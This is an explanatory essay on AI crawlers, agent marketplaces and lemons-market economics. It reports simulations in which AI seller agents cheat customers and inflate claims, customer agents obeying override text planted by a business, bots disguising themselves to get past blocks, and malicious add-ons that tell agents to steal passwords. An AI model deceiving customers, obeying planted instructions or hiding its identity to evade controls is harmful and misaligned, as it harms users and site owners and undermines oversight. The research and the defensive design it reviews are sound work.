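Nobody can tell from these data whether honest crawlers are punished for identifying themselves. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits a day, 900 from people and 100 from declared bots, and the bots then disguise 40 of their visits as human. The site's records will show a 40% fall in AI traffic and 40 more human visits. An owner who had just banned AI bots would probably think the ban was working.

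A few figures fit such a shift. Visits by Perplexity's declared bots to TollBit's sites fell by 19% in one quarter of 2025, while overall AI traffic grew. TollBit suggested that Perplexity might have turned to outside scrapers or disguised bots, but it had no direct evidence. OpenAI's share of all bot traffic seen by Cloudflare fell from 9.2% in January 2026 to 4.7% in September, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), but this could equally mean that other companies' bots grew faster.

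Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about 80-fold in a year, while scraper traffic grew sevenfold, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN reported by Fortune (2026). Crawlers that collect training data still accounted for 67.5% of AI traffic, but their share was shrinking. Many of the new agents work inside ordinary browsers, so undeclared visits have very likely grown. But an agent that books a table does a different job from a crawler that collects training text, so the growth in agents doesn't show that honest crawlers stopped crawling or that their operators began hiding their identity.

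Crawlers' incentive to hide their identity has grown. Websites deliberately refused 23.8% of crawler requests in SEOmator's data in September 2026. A broader measure, which also includes requests for missing pages, rose from 33.1% in January to 38.1% in September.

TollBit once asked Google's Gemini assistant to search a website, then checked the site's records and found a bot that Google's documentation didn't mention. Researchers could run a better, more systematic test by publishing pages that nobody else has a reason to visit, asking each assistant about them and recording every visit. If they banned the declared bots from a random half of the pages, they could see whether a ban stops the visits or leads to visits from software that identifies itself as the Chrome browser.

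### The site owner's right to refuse

From a site owner's point of view, refusing an honest crawler isn't necessarily unfair. A publisher that doesn't want its articles used for training has the same reason to refuse a polite training crawler as a rude one, and disclosing the crawler's purpose doesn't entitle its operator to the articles.

Site owners also have practical reasons to refuse crawlers. Heavy scraping has knocked some sites offline. In the first half of 2026, European publishers in TollBit's data received one human visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots, so they paid to serve the bots and gained few readers who might see their advertisements. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* argues that refusals bots can't ignore made content scarce, which gave publishers something to sell. Cloudflare sells the tools for refusing bots, but its argument is sound,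 though limited, because few companies will pay for content they can take for free.

Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, including visits from human readers, according to PPC Land.

### When the bot works for a reader

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take the same view of their equivalent bots. On this view, the bot is more like a browser than a crawler, and browsers aren't expected to check robots.txt before opening a public page. Anthropic says all its bots follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. If site owners rely only on robots.txt to block bots, Anthropic's users get fewer pages than OpenAI's.

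The argument is good when a person wants to read one page. It is weaker when an assistant reads thirty pages to write an answer and the person sees none of them, because the site owner then serves thirty pages without gaining a reader.

American courts have begun to consider a similar question. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

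The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. Mealey's' *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) notes that the judges stressed the limits of their decision. The decision seems to offer little help to a training crawler, since no user directs it.

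The appeals court refused on 10 September to reconsider its ruling against Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, from its store.

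Amazon has so far failed to stop a shopping agent through the courts, but it can still try to block one by technical means. Blocking works best on agents Amazon can recognise, which gives developers another reason to make their agents look like Chrome.

### Does a signature help?

A bot's name is easy to copy, as Duke's false Googlebots showed. Sites can check whether a visit comes from an internet address that the named company uses, but this fails for an agent that runs on a customer's computer or a rented server. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses digital signatures instead. The bot's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the bot uses to sign each request. The site checks the signature against the public key, and an impostor can't produce a valid one without the secret key.

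A signature proves who sent the bot but doesn't show how it will behave. A site can use it to admit a bot it trusts or refuse one it dislikes, with less risk of error either way.

The closest evidence comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and labels bots "Verified" when it has confirmed who runs them. It used to admit all Verified bots by default. PPC Land reports that, under rules announced in July 2026, the label only makes a bot eligible for access, and whether it gets in depends on what it does. On domains that have joined since 15 September, Cloudflare by default admits search crawlers but blocks training crawlers and user-directed agents from pages with advertisements. Bots without the label remain blocked.

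A Verified search crawler therefore benefits from being identified, but a Verified shopping agent does no better on those pages than an unverified one. Both shopping agents may do worse than one that passes for a person.

Whether signing pays depends on how often disguise fails. Suppose sites would admit a signed agent to 60% of the pages it wants, while their defences catch a disguised agent on 20% of its visits. Disguise gets it 80% of the pages, so signing costs it a quarter of what it could have had. Signing becomes the better choice if defences catch more than 40% of disguised visits, or if sites admit signed agents to more than 80% of pages. (A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity might sign sooner.)

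TollBit wants the law to require automated visitors to identify themselves. This would change crawlers' incentives only if someone could catch the ones that didn't comply. Otherwise, the companies most likely to comply would be those that already identify themselves, and sites would find them even easier to block.

Site owners can also reward honesty by admitting more of the bots that declare themselves, and some already do when they get something in return. OpenAI uses separate names for its training and search crawlers, and whether a site can appear in ChatGPT's search answers depends on access by the search crawler. SEOmator cites an October 2026 scan of 4,261 robots.txt files, in which 546 banned the training crawler, GPTBot, while 279 banned the search crawler and 316 allowed it by name.

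## Are AI agent marketplaces already markets for lemons?

A website can use a signature to check who runs a bot, but not whether the bot is any good. People who hire AI agents, or install add-ons for them, have the same problem. In Akerlof's market for lemons, good sellers leave because buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Research on AI agents offers fairly good evidence that buyers can't see quality and that some suppliers are harmful, but very little evidence on whether good suppliers leave.

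### Can people tell a good agent from a bad one?

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received $100 and, in a short interview, told the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office chat system without consulting them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

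Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees didn't learn how the runs differed until the end.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

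People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. Employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when shown both. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

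But a survey of 28 people could easily miss a modest preference for Opus. The two agents had also bought and sold different things, and someone who got a book they wanted may not care about a few dollars. The employees didn't choose or pay for their agents, so the experiment can't show how hidden quality affects prices. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service. If they can't tell Opus from Haiku, they would presumably offer about the same for either, which is how Akerlof's car market begins to fail.

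### What an agent's listing leaves out

An AI agent looking for another agent to hire may know even less. Two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), govern how agents describe themselves. An MCP tool has a name, a description, and input and output formats. An A2A agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Mittal points out that neither standard has a field for how often the answers are right, what evidence supports an agent's claims or when those claims expire. An agent that summarises contracts correctly 92% of the time and one that does so 55% of the time can publish identical cards.

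The supplier can also switch to a cheaper model without changing the card. Errors build up when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

A store can fill a gap in the protocol by publishing test results or reviews beside each listing, but these may reveal little about how well a product works. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined add-ons for software engineering, including those in ClawHub, a large store of add-ons for AI agents. It found that ClawHub's evaluations mainly cover whether an add-on is safe to reuse and don't directly test whether it works in a new setting.

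### Why free claims are worthless

In Mittal's model, suppliers can claim anything at no cost and nobody checks. If customers paid more for agents that claimed to be 92% reliable, every supplier would make that claim. Customers would learn nothing from it and would pay every supplier according to average reliability, as employers do with average productivity in Spence's pooling outcome.

As in Autor's car market, whether good suppliers then leave depends on the average quality of all suppliers. Suppose reliable agents are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, and customers pay $1 per job for each percentage point of reliability they expect. If half the suppliers are reliable, every supplier gets $73.50 per job. Reliable suppliers who could earn $80 elsewhere would leave, and once only unreliable ones remained, the price would drop to $55. If 80% of suppliers were reliable at the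 start, the price would be $84.60 and the reliable ones would stay.

A market can also fail through moral hazard, where suppliers stay but let quality slip. Making an agent reliable takes money, and a supplier who spends it gets the same price as one who doesn't. Mittal proves that under these assumptions nobody invests in reliability.

A test can prevent both problems if faking a pass costs more than it gains, as with the credential described earlier. Here the gain is $37 a job, the difference between $55 and $92.

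The risk of losing future business also adds to the cost of faking. Mittal approximates this loss as

future loss = chance of getting caught × gain from faking × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

where δ is how much a supplier values next period's income compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9 and the chance of getting caught is 5% per period, the loss is about $17, which is too little to deter faking by itself. It exceeds $37 once the chance of getting caught passes one in nine. A supplier who can start again under a new name loses much less.

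Mittal also simulated such a market, using the same reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.92. Half the suppliers began by investing in reliability. When nobody checked their claims, almost all of them stopped investing within a few rounds, and customers got work that was right 55% of the time. When faking cost 1.5 times what it gained, reliability stayed near 92%. The market switched between these outcomes exactly where the cost of faking equalled the gain, as the proof requires.

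The simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't measure a real market. Mittal chose the reliabilities, used no language model, and says the numbers are not empirical evidence. The simulated suppliers decide only whether to invest, so the simulation can't show suppliers leaving the market.

The unreliable suppliers in this model may be mistaken rather than exploitative. A language model can confidently misdescribe its own abilities, and its supplier may believe the description. A market could therefore fill up with poor agents whose suppliers are all honest, and penalties for lying would do little to improve it.

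### Markets run by AI agents

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests how AI agents behave when sellers know more than buyers. It simulates markets for services such as car repair, where the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the fix. Each market has four experts and four customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Each customer is equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the experts can tell which. A basic treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only minor problems, while a full treatment costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and staying away is worth 1.6. Experts set their prices, and customers then choose an expert or stay away. An expert can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the full treatment after giving the basic one.

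When the agents met only once and no rules applied, customers stayed away entirely in most versions. Experts with no particular goal charged about 5 for the basic treatment and 8 for the full one, and always planned to give the basic one and charge for the full one. A customer who accepted would pay 8 for a 50% chance of a cure worth 10, an average loss of 3, so staying away was the right decision. In economic theory, competition would push the price of the full treatment down to 3, and customers would then come even though they expected to be cheated. GPT-5.1's experts never charged that little for it.

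However, nearly all customers took part when experts were told to maximise the combined earnings of both sides, though those experts charged so little that they lost money. Liability, which obliged experts to cure the problem, also brought in every customer, whatever the experts' goal. A rule that let customers see which treatment they got, and made experts charge accordingly, worked for only some goals.

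When the game lasted 16 rounds instead of one, most customers came back because experts cut their prices. But experts who were self-interested or had no particular goal kept cheating. Customers looked at the price and ignored how much an expert stood to gain by cheating them.

Erlei and Meub compared these results with those of an earlier experiment in which people played the same game. The table shows the version with repeated rounds, no rules and no way to recognise an expert from one round to the next. The AI experts in this version had no particular goal.

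| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| How often customers chose to buy | 77% | 73% |
| Customers per expert who had any | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average price paid | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Serious problems given too little treatment | almost 100% | 73% |

Letting customers recognise experts raised customers' total earnings over the 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when the experts had no particular goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when the experts were self-interested. That $55 was about half of what customers would have earned by staying away.

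These markets broke down, but for a different reason than in Akerlof's model. All four experts in a market had the same model and the same goal, so there were no honest sellers for dishonest ones to drive out. The experiments show that hidden information can lead AI sellers to cheat and scare customers away, but they didn't test what would happen to an honest expert competing with three cheats. The results also depend heavily on instructions, since a sentence telling experts to care about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment.

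### Why a few sellers win most of the business

The concentration in Erlei and Meub's markets came from customers choosing whoever looked cheapest. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) found another cause in a simulated job market where clients see an agent's ratings but not its skill. One person can do only so many jobs at once, but a supplier can run many copies of an AI agent, so the agents with the best ratings can take every job they are competitive for.

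Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds, because agents could then specialise.

Concentration isn't necessarily a sign of a lemons market. If ratings are accurate, the best agents win, the opposite of what Akerlof feared. But if customers choose on price alone, the winner may be whoever spends least on quality. In another of Chiu and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents that could see the previous round's winning prices undercut one another and spent less time training. Whether customers choose by ratings or price, a good newcomer with no ratings may struggle to get started.

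### Do buyers use the information they have?

If quality is the missing information, publishing it should help. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people who made 30 decisions each, such as whether a loan application deserved approval or a hotel review was fake. For each decision, people could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. (That is much worse than tossing a coin, so the lemons were more harmful than most real ones would be.)

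Some people saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was useful but didn't identify the third of the lemons that also had high scores. A small group saw a second label that identified the remaining lemons.

The accuracy label didn't make people use AI more often, but it helped them choose better systems. When three of the ten systems were lemons, people with the label got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions. When six were lemons, the gain was 0.8, and when nine were, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this decline occurs because lemons make up a larger share of the systems left after people rule out the low scores. Someone who avoids every low score is left with one lemon among eight systems when the market has three lemons, and three among four when it has nine.

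The experiment tested full information only with nine lemons, and people avoided them almost completely. But people handed over just 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was 90% accurate. As a result, they earned roughly a fifth less than they could have. A supplier that proves its quality may therefore still lose customers who would rather decide for themselves.

People without labels also misjudged the market as a whole. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and they barely improved with practice. In Akerlof's account, prices fall because buyers know the average quality. Buyers who are too optimistic about a bad market would keep paying, which could slow the departure of good suppliers, while buyers who are too suspicious of a good market could cause good suppliers to start leaving even though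 there are few lemons. The study held prices fixed and simulated the AI systems, so suppliers could not respond.

AI agents might use information better than people do, since an agent can question dozens of businesses without getting tired. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses that sold meals or home improvements. GPT-5 came close to the best possible result for its customers, even though it had to search for suitable businesses and ask about details such as parking.

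More choice made the results worse, however. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell from about 2,000 points to 1,400 for GPT-5 and from 1,800 to 600 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer, which rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for being good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer 93% of the time, and GPT-4o did so every time.

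Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses try to manipulate the customer agents with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text meant to override an agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it tried to override their instructions, and the two smaller models also fell for fake credentials and reviews. An honest business could therefore lose anywhere from none to all of its customers to a cheat, depending on which models the customers used. The experiment used 2025 models trading invented goods, and newer models may be harder to fool.

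### Malicious add-ons

Real stores already contain suppliers who are plainly exploiters. A "skill" is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an AI agent a task such as editing presentations. ClawHub is the public store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A malicious skill can instruct the agent to copy its user's passwords or files and send them to a thief, while the user believes the agent is doing the advertised job.

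Anyone with a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could originally publish on ClawHub. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a large campaign of malicious skills, later known as ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports the early counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best later count in *From Instructions to Exploits*. They used software to flag 2,473 suspect skills, then tested and read them to confirm which were malicious. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the store's own automated verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

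| When | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | *ASTELD* |
| Later, as the store grew | over 10,700 | at least 824 | about 8% | *ASTELD* |
| April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Koc and colleagues |

The falling share doesn't prove that the store drove exploiters out, because each team used its own method and the store was growing fast. Zhao and colleagues' figure is also a minimum, since their software could have missed some malicious skills. Still, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills they found remained identifiable by 15 July. ClawHub had probably removed most of them, although publishers can also withdraw or rename their own skills.

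Counting skills also exaggerates the number of exploiters. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and one account had published 677 of them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise concludes that the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns. If the store had 1,000 publishers at the time, twelve exploiters would have been 1.2% of them. But the risk to users depends on what they install, and the attackers had inflated their download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

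*Technical Report* (2026), on threats from agent skills, reports 76 manually confirmed malicious skills and describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names or accounts. These attackers didn't need a lemons market, because publishing cost them almost nothing and stolen passwords are valuable whether or not honest developers stay. Removing a skill also does them little harm if they can republish it.

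### What the stores check now

ClawHub now scans each skill in three ways. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus programs, a second scanner searches for known dangerous patterns in the code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. An AI model then weighs the results and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

The scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 468. This is partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the store judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7% of those but 75% of the merely suspicious ones. Using several scanners therefore catches more problems than using one, but it also gives an honest developer more ways to get a warning.

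ClawHub labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the store. If 1% of all its skills, about 675, were malicious and every one of them carried a warning, around 25,000 warnings would still be on skills that weren't malicious. Many of those skills might deserve a warning for other reasons, such as storing passwords carelessly. Others may need broad permissions to do their job, and Koc and colleagues say that a SkillSpector finding often reflects how much damage a skill could do rather than any abuse. Because the labels come from software, nobody can say how many are wrong.

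Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that automatic removal would be risky. Of the 2,473 skills they suspected, they confirmed only about a quarter as malicious. A store that deleted every suspected skill would have removed about three unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one, though some of the unconfirmed ones may have been malicious too.

The checks also miss things. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm built a harmless test skill to see whether scanners would catch it, and every scanner the firm tried marked it safe. One test doesn't give a detection rate, but it shows that a clean result doesn't guarantee a skill is safe.

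The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans an official plugin marketplace for its agent platform, Harness, which had 1.54 million daily users in early November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Outside developers had already made about 35,000 plugins, and around 60% of active users had made or installed at least one, according to *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

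DeepSeek has promised better plugin security and is considering rewards for developers, including free use of its models and promotion of their work. It has not published the rules for these rewards. The rewards could offset the cost of security checks for honest developers, but if DeepSeek gave them to anyone who uploads a plugin, it would also be rewarding exploiters for joining.

### Have honest developers left?

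The part of the lemons claim about honest sellers leaving the market is untested. The ClawHub counts are snapshots of skills, so they don't measure how many honest developers have given up, never published because of the checks, or had a listing removed by mistake. The simulations don't test it either, because they kept the same sellers throughout or relied on assumptions about how sellers would behave.

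ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to 67,453 in about four months, so the market doesn't appear to be collapsing. It could still be losing good developers if more people are joining than leaving. A skill can also stay in the store long after its author stops maintaining it, so a developer's departure may not change the count.

Akerlof's mechanism may not apply to every store, because it works through prices and some developers give their skills away. These developers might instead quit because an unexplained warning scares users off, or because malicious copies rank higher in the search results. They would then resemble Wikipedia's well-meaning newcomers more than the owners of good used cars.

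Koc and colleagues plan to publish a set of human-checked labels, which should show how often ClawHub's warnings are wrong. To find out whether a wrong warning makes an honest developer quit, researchers would have to track the developers.

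## How could an agent marketplace keep the honest and remove the exploiters?

An operator can try to keep its remaining honest developers without knowing how many have already left. Economists and computer scientists have proposed remedies that make cheating less profitable, honest participation easier, or both. Agent marketplaces are so new that most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations and older markets.

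### Tests that are expensive to fake

Suppose a marketplace tests each new agent on 20 tasks with known answers and lists only those that get at least 16 right. An agent that is right 92% of the time, like the reliable ones in Mittal's model, has a 98% chance of passing, compared with 2% for an agent that is right 55% of the time. A good supplier pays little more than the price of running 20 tasks, but a bad supplier has to improve the agent or keep trying. Submitting the bad agent 50 times under different names would give it a 61% chance of passing at least once, so the marketplace also has to limit retries.

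A passing test result goes out of date when the supplier switches the agent to a cheaper model. Mittal proposes that each listing state the agent's measured reliability, the evidence for it, the model version and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. A new version would cancel the old results and require a new test. A dishonest supplier could conceal the switch, so the marketplace would also need to mix test tasks in with ordinary jobs. The tests would have to look like real work, or the supplier could send them to a better model.

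Independent testers could save every customer from running its own tests. Mittal wants testers to publish signed records that anyone can check by rerunning the test, and to post a bond that harmed customers could claim if a rerun showed that a score was inflated. But Mittal accepts that a supplier and a tester who collude can still profit until customers notice. A public record also won't reveal a biased choice of questions.

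Some honest suppliers may need tests to catch false claims made by their own software. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI models acting for sellers rewrote the descriptions of data tools over several rounds, and another model listed which of twelve data fields each tool would provide, according to its description. Descriptions by one of the five seller models ended up with several times as many unsupported claims as the originals, while those by the other four stayed close to the originals. An honest supplier could therefore publish inflated claims unintentionally by letting the wrong model write its listing. Comparing the description with a sample of the tool's output is an easy way to catch this.

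Even with a good test, only about 58% of suppliers in Mittal's simulation ended up investing in reliability. For the others, the extra income from being recognised as reliable didn't cover the cost of becoming reliable and passing the test. A more expensive test would leave fewer reliable agents.

The bigger problem is that these tests measure skill rather than honesty, so they are much better at removing incompetent suppliers than dishonest ones. A malicious add-on can edit presentations perfectly while it copies the user's passwords, and its supplier can add the harmful part after the test.

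### Putting money behind a claim

A supplier can stake money on a claim and lose it if the claim turns out to be false. It can also post a refundable bond, a deposit that covers its conduct in general and that it gets back if it leaves with a clean record. Either one costs an honest supplier much less than an exploiter if mistakes are rare.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives AI sellers in a simulated market an option of this kind, called a truth warrant. A seller that offers one and advertises honestly keeps all its profit. If a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, the seller loses points regardless of how much it earned from the sale.

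*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested staked claims in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. It reports that AI agents deceived buyers and that staking limited the deception, but the abstract doesn't say by how much. Less deception also doesn't mean that honest sellers would stay if a real marketplace asked them to put up their own money.

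Many honest suppliers couldn't afford a large enough stake. In Mittal's example, an unreliable supplier gains $37 on a $92 job by passing as reliable. If customers catch half of all false claims, a stake of more than $74 makes this unprofitable. If they catch only a fifth, the stake has to exceed $185, about twice the price of the job. A supplier with 100 jobs open at once would then need to set aside more than $18,500. A large company or a well-funded fraudster can do that, but a student with an excellent agent probably can't.

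The operator could instead hold back part of each payment until customers have had time to complain. Small suppliers would wait longer for their money but wouldn't need savings. Catching more false claims also helps, because the stake can then be smaller.

A stake has no effect if nobody challenges the claim, and a customer who can't tell that a contract summary is wrong won't challenge it. So staking suits claims that someone can check, such as whether a program runs or a delivery arrives. We have learned little from simulations so far. *LLM eBay* (2026), for instance, compares ways of verifying claims in a market where 40% of 50 suppliers misreport, but it covers only one round of trading, so it leaves out bonds, random audits and reputation.

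### Warnings, penalties and appeals

Suppose inspectors wrongly penalise an honest supplier in 5% of months and catch an exploiter in 20%. Over ten months, the honest supplier gets an average of 0.5 penalties and the exploiter gets 2, which is four times as many. If the operator replaced the first penalty with a warning, the averages would fall to about 0.1 and 1.1, so the exploiter would get eleven times as many. The operator could then raise each later penalty from 20 to 36. On average, exploiters would lose about as much as before, while honest suppliers would lose almost two-thirds less.

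This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If a scanner misreads the same harmless line of code every month, the honest supplier soon runs out of warnings. Warnings are also unsuitable for serious harm. A supplier who steals passwords should be removed the first time, and an exploiter who plans a single large fraud won't be deterred by the penalty for a second one.

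In serious cases, the operator can act first and investigate afterwards. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that people alone can't keep up with agents that trade at machine speed, so they propose three layers of oversight. AI systems watch the market and flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators can freeze an account or payment while they collect evidence, and people review the most complex, unusual or high-stakes cases.

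A temporary freeze is still a penalty. A supplier with thin margins may not survive two weeks without income, even if a reviewer later clears it, so the speed of the appeal matters as much as its accuracy. Reviews also take time. If one in ten of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub labelled suspicious led to an appeal, and each appeal took half an hour, reviewers would need about 1,275 hours.

Exploiters will also appeal, and AI can write them a persuasive letter for almost nothing. The marketplace could charge a fee for each appeal and refund it if the appeal succeeds. If honest suppliers win 80% of their appeals and exploiters win 20%, then with a fee of 5, honest suppliers pay an average of 1 per appeal and exploiters pay 4.

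Successful appeals may also improve behaviour, as the study of blocked Wikipedia editors tentatively suggested.

In the worked example, the price could stay at 10 and the detection rate at 20%, while appeals halve the wrongful-penalty rate from 5% to 2.5% and simpler paperwork cuts honest participants' compliance cost from 3 to 1. If so, an honest participant earns 8.5 instead of 6, and 68 of the 80 stay. Nothing changes for the 20 exploiters, so they all stay and make up 23% of participants. That is better than the 29% under the original rule but still worse than the 20% with no rule.

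Now double the penalty to 40 as well. Honest participants earn 8 and 64 of them stay. Exploiters earn 6, and only 12 stay.

| | Honest participants | Exploiters | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Original rule | 48 | 20 | 29% |
| Fewer mistakes and simpler paperwork | 68 | 20 | 23% |
| Double penalty only | 40 | 12 | 23% |
| All of these changes | 64 | 12 | 16% |
| All of these changes, but appeals free half the exploiters caught | 64 | 20 | 24% |

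A heavy penalty does much less damage when it seldom falls on innocent suppliers. The 16% figure assumes that appeals don't help exploiters and that the simpler paperwork still costs them 1 to fake. The result depends heavily on the appeals, as the last row shows. If they free more than a quarter of the exploiters whom inspectors catch, the market is worse off than with no rule.

### Lower penalties for owning up

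A supplier may be the first to discover a fault in its own agent, such as a loss of accuracy after an update. Under the original rule in the worked example, reporting the fault brings a guaranteed penalty of 20. Inspectors catch only one case in five, so the average penalty for staying silent is 4, and even an honest supplier has a good reason to keep quiet.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out a remedy in which people who report themselves pay slightly less than the average penalty for staying silent, or just under 4 in this case. Breaking the rule costs about as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes. But inspectors no longer have to search for those who come forward, and people who dislike risk prefer a small certain penalty to a chance of a large one.

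Self-reporting may reduce inspectors' work only slightly where faults are rare. If inspectors can check 20 of 100 suppliers and ten suppliers report themselves, they can check 20 of the remaining 90, which raises the detection rate only from 20% to 22%. In an agent marketplace, the larger benefit is probably that customers hear about a fault sooner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for reporting incidents and for undoing an agent's actions. With both, a supplier whose agent had booked the wrong flights could report the error and cancel the bookings before anyone travelled.

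Some suppliers would cheat on purpose and then confess to get the lower penalty. In the worked example, they would gain 5 from cheating and pay 4 after confessing, so they would still profit. They would also have profited by staying silent, because the detection rate is too low, and leniency doesn't correct that. An operator can limit the abuse by reserving the lower penalty for suppliers that report before an inspection begins, repair the harm and don't repeatedly commit the same fault.

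A password thief is unlikely to use the self-reporting scheme, because confessing would end the theft. If most of the suppliers that report themselves are honest, leniency makes it easier to stay honest without helping the thieves. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is theoretical, though, so an agent marketplace would have to find out which suppliers actually report themselves.

### Names that suppliers can't easily discard

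Warnings, bonds and reputations stop working if a supplier can start again under a new name. In the improved version of the worked example, an exploiter who can replace a banned account for 5 will never pay the penalty of 40. All 20 exploiters stay, and their share of suppliers rises from 16% to 24%. The rule does better than no rule only if starting again costs more than 30.

An entry fee of 30 would achieve this, but honest newcomers would pay it too. A newcomer who earns 2 more per period in this market than elsewhere would need 15 periods to recover the fee.

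Free entry burdens newcomers too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled people who deal with a series of strangers and can change their names for free. Because any newcomer could be a cheat with a fresh name, the others do best to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, badly until they have proved themselves. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while new names are free.

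*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers, in which one hidden owner ran some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations, while the fake sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The fake sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10% to 17% when there were nine. The buyers therefore avoided most of the fakes, although they didn't use the difference in reputations systematically. They also became warier in general, and bids fell from about 10 per step with three fake sellers to 6 with nine.

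The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the percentages are rough. But the simulation suggests that a lasting name can help even when buyers don't fully use the record attached to it.

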